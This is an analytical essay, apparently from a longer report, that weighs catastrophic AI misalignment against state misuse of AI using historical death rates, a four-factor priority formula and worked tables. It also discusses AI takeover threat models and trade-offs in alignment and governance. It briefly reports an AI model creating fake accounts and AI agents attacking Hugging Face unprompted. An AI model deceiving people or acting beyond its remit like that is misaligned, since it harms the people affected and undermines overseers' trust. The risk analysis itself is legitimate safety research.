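Expert estimates differ most from historical death tolls on misalignment. The Delphi panel put it within a few points of weapons and concentration of power, whereas someone who classes it with technological accidents would put it far below state misuse. The experts' reasons are better than the analogy with dams and reactors because they concern what AI systems can do and how developers train them. Their numbers are still uncertain. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about risks with no historical base rate, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities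 and concentration of power, than about risks with past cases to consult, such as cybercrime.

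## Turning historical rates into priorities

Knowing how likely each catastrophe is does not settle where an extra year of work should go. A risk can be large and still be a poor choice if nobody knows how to reduce it. One way to combine these considerations is to multiply four factors:

value of extra effort = historical rate × change due to AI × loss if it happens × share of the risk the effort removes

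If the loss is a number of deaths, the result is the expected number of deaths that the effort prevents each year.

The historical rate comes directly from counts of past events. The change due to AI is a multiplier, so 1 means AI makes no difference and 2 means it doubles the rate. Past cases help only indirectly in estimating this multiplier, as they did with the range of 0.5 to 3 for new state mass killings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI's contribution to misuse depends on the user's expertise, the model's reliability and the tools available. Anyone who claims that AI amplifies a harm therefore has to compare what the user could do with AI to what they could do without it.

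History shows how deadly past catastrophes were, but not how much weight to give future generations when estimating the loss from a new one. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. The second is only about 1 percent worse if we count just the people alive today, but far worse if we also count future generations, because civilisation could recover from the first.

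History is least helpful for estimating what share of the risk effort would remove, at least for AI. In other fields, that share has sometimes mattered more than the size of the problem. Work on treating diarrhoea, for example, may have saved more lives than world peace would have. 80,000 Hours estimates that this work helped cut yearly deaths from diarrhoea by 3 million over five decades, while wars and political famines killed about 2 million people a year in the twentieth century.

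The formula does not work for misalignment. No AI has ever taken over a country, so the historical rate is zero, and multiplying it by any change due to AI still gives zero. A forecaster has to estimate the probability directly.

### A worked case

Steinhardt's rate for catastrophes that kill at least 10 percent of humanity is 0.002 a year. Five of the seventeen worst catastrophes on his list were wars, so suppose that war and state violence account for 5/17 of the rate. Suppose also that AI doubles it. Over 25 years, the chance of such an event is

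0.002 × 5/17 × 2 × 25 = 0.0294,

or about 3 percent. If the event would kill 10 percent of 8 billion people, the expected toll is 0.0294 × 800 million, or about 24 million deaths.

Extinction would kill all 8 billion people, ten times as many, so a tenth of the probability gives the same expected toll. A 0.3 percent chance of extinction from misalignment over the same 25 years matches war and state violence in expected deaths. If a year of work would remove the same share of either risk, it is equally valuable on either.

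The 5/17 share is the least reliable historical number here. None of the five wars killed 10 percent of humanity, and the calculation uses them to represent all state violence.

Steinhardt himself forecasts a much larger role for AI. He adds ten percentage points for it, which triples the total risk, while doubling the rate of war adds only 1.5 points. The ten points cover every way that AI could cause a catastrophe, and he did not split them between war and misalignment. If 3 percent of them (0.3 points) represent extinction from misalignment, the two risks in the worked case are equal.

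### When the ranking flips

The table below changes one assumption at a time, except that the last row builds on the one above it.

| Change to the worked case | Expected deaths in 25 years | Matching chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 million | 0.3% |
| AI halves the rate | 6 million | 0.07% |
| AI triples the rate | 35 million | 0.4% |
| Only the deaths that AI adds count | 12 million | 0.15% |
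| Wars' share is 2/11, as it has been since 1500 | 15 million | 0.2% |
| Half of the famines count as state violence | 42 million | 0.5% |
| Events kill 10 percent or more, as the exceedance formula implies | 54 million | 0.7% |
| Events that kill 1 to 10 percent count too | 108 million | 1.4% |

The row for deaths that AI adds is the fairest one for judging work on AI misuse, because half of the 24 million deaths would be expected even without AI, and rules about AI would do little to prevent those.

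The matching chance of extinction stays between 0.07 and 1.4 percent. Estimates for misalignment vary far more. The AI researchers' median of 5 percent would put misalignment ahead in every row, although their question also covered permanent disempowerment and had no 25-year limit. The sceptics' 0.12 percent would put it behind in all but one. So the ranking depends mostly on the probability of extinction from misalignment, which cannot be estimated from historical death tolls.

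Priorities also depend on how much an extra person can achieve. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but only tens work directly on stopping anyone from using AI to concentrate power. If each doubling of the workforce removes the same share of a risk, an extra person achieves about 33 times as much in a field of 30 as in a field of 1,000. If work on state violence had that advantage, the chance of extinction from misalignment would have to be about 10 percent, rather than 0.3 percent, for work on the two problems to be equally valuable.

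That advantage is probably overstated. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) points out that many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society already work against milder concentrations of power. Diplomats and soldiers also spend their careers trying to prevent wars. A newcomer who works on AI and power joins a small field that relies on these much larger ones.

Concern for future generations has the opposite effect. If extinction is a hundred times worse than the deaths of everyone alive today, the matching chance of extinction falls from 0.3 percent to 0.003 percent. But the worked case leaves out that a permanent dictatorship might also ruin the future. Someone who thinks such a dictatorship is as bad as extinction should worry equally about a 0.3 percent chance of either, however much weight they give the future.

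### Does harmful use come first?

Some people would prioritize misuse because it becomes dangerous earlier. They expect AI to improve gradually, so a system could help a person do great harm before any system could seize power by itself. OpenAI stopped users of its image generator DALL-E from making pictures of famous people, but people soon made them with Stable Diffusion, a freely available model. The abilities of more capable systems might also become available to everyone, even if a careful developer restricts them at first.

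This argument also affects how to read forecasts. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at 15 percent may be assuming that humanity gets far enough to build a system capable of it. Misuse of earlier systems might destroy civilisation before then, or frighten governments into stopping AI development. One defender of this argument concluded that the true risk from misalignment was well below 5 percent.

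The logic is sound, but the discount is too large. Lowering misalignment risk from 15 percent to 5 percent would require a two in three chance that misuse, or the reaction to it, stopped AI development first. The worked case gives a 3 percent chance of a catastrophic war. Even if any such war ended AI development for good, misalignment risk would fall only to about 14.6 percent.

The same defender expected work on misuse to also solve most of misalignment, because an AI that refuses a cunning enemy's orders to do harm should also avoid doing harm by accident. A critic replied that such an AI must first be under control, and must then also tell good instructions from bad ones. That seems right, and it means that building this AI would still require solving alignment.

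Critics also doubted that an AI able to destroy humanity on command would arrive much earlier than one able to do so unasked. At smaller scales, misuse has not consistently come first. In 2026, armies used AI to choose targets, and hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

Even if misuse becomes dangerous before misalignment does, work on alignment may need to start first because it could take longer. Suppose dangerous misuse is three years away and dangerous misalignment eight, but defences against misuse take two years to build and alignment takes ten. Work on alignment should then have started two years ago, although work on misuse could wait another year.

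### How each risk affects the other

In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, eight speakers reasoned that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so the danger comes from human misuse rather than from autonomous AI. But misuse can add to the danger from autonomous AI as well as draw attention away from it.

Steinhardt argues in *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse* that people who misuse AI tend to give it more aggressive aims and take fewer precautions. For example, a government might build an AI for a single cyberattack, like North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony. The AI could develop a general tendency to copy itself and infect new targets, and do damage far beyond the target its makers chose. Steinhardt thinks careful developers can probably solve misalignment if they work hard enough, so he expects some of the largest risks to come from careless actors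 and from combinations of misuse and misalignment.

The formula handles such cases badly because it scores each risk separately. Stopping a reckless government from deploying an AI like this would reduce both risks, so counting the benefit only under misuse would understate it.

### Does alignment make misuse easier?

Better alignment may reduce the chance of an AI takeover while making a human takeover easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a catastrophic plan usually has many steps, and that nobody can carry it out with an AI that does not reliably follow instructions. A would-be dictator who cannot trust AI therefore has a reason to hold back, and better alignment would remove that reason.

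They do not think this conflict is inevitable, because it depends partly on whose goals the AI shares. A small group can use an AI that serves only them against everyone else, but an AI that serves everyone whose interests matter morally has no outsiders to harm. This protection is fragile in practice, because whoever controls a model can retrain it with the same alignment techniques.

Some properties that protect against misalignment would also help a tyrant. Safety researchers often want AI that people can correct after it is built, and a ruler could use that property to give it new goals. An AI that follows its owners' wishes as they change is less likely to act against them than one that sticks to their original wishes, but it is also more useful for a long campaign of repression.

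China already uses alignment methods for political control. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites reports that China's internet regulator requires AI companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Training a model to refuse these prompts is technically much like training it not to explain how to build a bomb. Ball and Hackemann still want alignment research to continue. Their evidence is about censorship and manipulation rather than killing.

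The philosopher Inchul Yum went further in 2024, arguing that progress on alignment would probably make the world less safe overall. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that Yum made the wrong comparison. Yum weighed AI's benefits, such as cancer detection, against harms such as surveillance. Most of these benefits and harms depend on advances that will probably happen whether or not anyone solves alignment, so they are weak evidence of what alignment itself would change. Yum also omitted the main harm that alignment research aims to prevent, a misalignment catastrophe.

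The worked case shows how much this omission matters. If alignment research cuts a 3 percent chance of extinction by a tenth, it prevents 24 million expected deaths, and it would have to double the risk from war and state violence to cancel that benefit. If the chance of extinction is only 0.3 percent, the same proportional cut prevents 2.4 million expected deaths, and a 10 percent increase in that risk would cancel it. Yum's conclusion is therefore plausible only to someone who already thinks catastrophic misalignment is very unlikely.

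### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

The trade-off also depends on which kind of takeover would be worse. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking human takeover would be. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AI systems for being kind and honest. Developers can also monitor an AI during training far more closely than society can monitor a person.

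The comparison should be between humans and AIs that would seize power, because most of either never would. A human who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic. An AI that did so would be at least partly misaligned, but Davidson suggests that its developers might have succeeded in giving it decent values and failed only to make it accept human control.

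Davidson admits that future training could weaken the argument. Companies may train AI mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, where it earns rewards for getting results rather than for being kind. An AI trained this way might develop drives that lead it to waste much of the future on things people do not value. The fake accounts that Claude Mythos 5 created are another reason to doubt the argument, since they suggest that pleasant conversation is weak evidence of how an AI will act when it has a task to finish.

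A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had already compared the two and concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation. One reason is that people's values are more familiar. Most people enjoy friendship, love and games, and a human ruler would probably keep some of these in the world. An AI's values could be much better or much worse.

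AI could also change what kind of person becomes a tyrant. Past dictators had to outmanoeuvre and frighten many rivals, but seizing power with AI might depend more on technical skill and foresight, which have no obvious link to cruelty. A ruler nobody could threaten might also be less violent, although Hadshar warns that spite and fanatical ideology would remain.

Neither argument is strong enough to give one kind of takeover much more weight in the formula. But the worked case needs a correction, because it treated every misalignment catastrophe as extinction. An AI could take control and leave most people alive. If only one takeover in four killed everyone, the chance of takeover would have to be 1.2 percent, rather than 0.3 percent, to match the expected deaths from war and state violence. The loss of human control in the other three cases would be a further harm that a count of deaths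 leaves out.

### Measures that affect one risk or both

| Measure | Effect on state misuse | Effect on misalignment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Reduces it | Probably reduces it | Does not restrain a government that owns the model |
| Audits for hidden goals and loyalties | Reduces it | Reduces it | Auditors need deep access |
| Slowing races between developers | Reduces it | Reduces it | Rivals have to cooperate |
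| Legal limits on state use | Reduces it | Little direct effect | Rulers can ignore or repeal them |
| Better alignment training | May increase it | Reduces it | Whoever controls the model chooses its goals |
| Publishing model weights | Could go either way | Could go either way | Nobody can take them back |
| Centralised development | Could go either way | May reduce it | One project holds most of the power |

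Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, someone who steals them can retrain the model for any purpose, much as its designers can. Good security would therefore keep powerful AI from foreign governments and terrorists. It would also make it harder for an AI to copy itself elsewhere, and for an insider to give a model secret loyalties.

Restraining a government that legally controls an AI requires different measures. Hadshar's suggestions include training AI to follow the law, writing limits into contracts between governments and AI companies, and protecting whistleblowers. These measures could shift power instead of limiting it. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power but might make it easier for an official to do so.

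Publishing a model's weights spreads power more widely and lets independent researchers study the model. It also gives malicious users the same access, so they can remove its safety training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect publishing weights to reduce one risk while increasing the other in at least some situations, but they do not say which effect is larger overall.

Centralised development involves the sharpest trade-off. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers what would happen if the US moved all such work into a single government-run project. The project could effectively ban large training runs elsewhere by monopolising the necessary computing power. A sole developer would face less pressure to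 cut corners on safety, and fewer people could misuse the most capable systems. But a careless or badly secured project might do more damage than having no central project.

Suppose a central project would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 4 percent to 3 percent and raise the chance of a human takeover from 1 percent to 2 percent. The total would stay at 5 percent, so the project's value would depend on which kind of takeover is worse. Nobody has a reliable answer, which is a good reason to prefer measures whose value doesn't depend on the answer. In the forum post *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar mentions the argument that concentrating power is the only way to stop an AI takeover, but admits that her objection to it rests mostly on common sense and aesthetics.

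Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find more room for agreement in governance than in technical work. They list independent risk assessments before release, clearer liability for harm, and checks on who is buying access to AI. Even if one of these measures greatly reduced misuse, there is no clear reason to think it would increase misalignment. They expect such measures to help most against misuse and gradual loss of control, because laws could do little about a very powerful AI that had already decided to take over.

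### What major organisations prioritise

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years its main article on the subject was mostly about AI with goals opposed to human interests. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the organization widened its coverage because more issues had become apparent as AI advanced. Its guide now lists loss of control over advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics as nearly tied for first place.

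The guide ranks problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability. Scale roughly corresponds to the rate, the multiplier and the loss in the formula above. Neglectedness and solvability together determine how much of the risk extra effort removes. Concentration of power ranks high partly because few people work on it.

80,000 Hours lists "catastrophic AI misuse" separately and lower down, among its emerging priorities. But its core problems include engineered pandemics, great power conflict and concentration of power, and state misuse of AI could contribute to all three, so the lower listing does not mean that it considers misuse unimportant.

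Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* describes a fund that has made more than 570 grants. It lists misuse, accidents, loss of control and drastic social change as risks without ranking them. The fund supports technical safety research, policy work and the training of people for both fields.

The constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes, lists a global takeover by either AIs or a group of humans among the most catastrophic outcomes. It explicitly includes Anthropic and its employees among the humans who might attempt one. The company has an obvious interest in appearing trustworthy, but Anthropic at least acknowledges that an AI developer could misuse its own systems.

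A high ranking does not always mean that more people should start work now. Hadshar considers extreme power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems, yet advises most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly for now. Publicity about how a small group could seize power might give someone the idea, or persuade rivals to act first. The share of the risk removed in the formula would then be negative, so the larger the risk, the more harm badly planned work would do.
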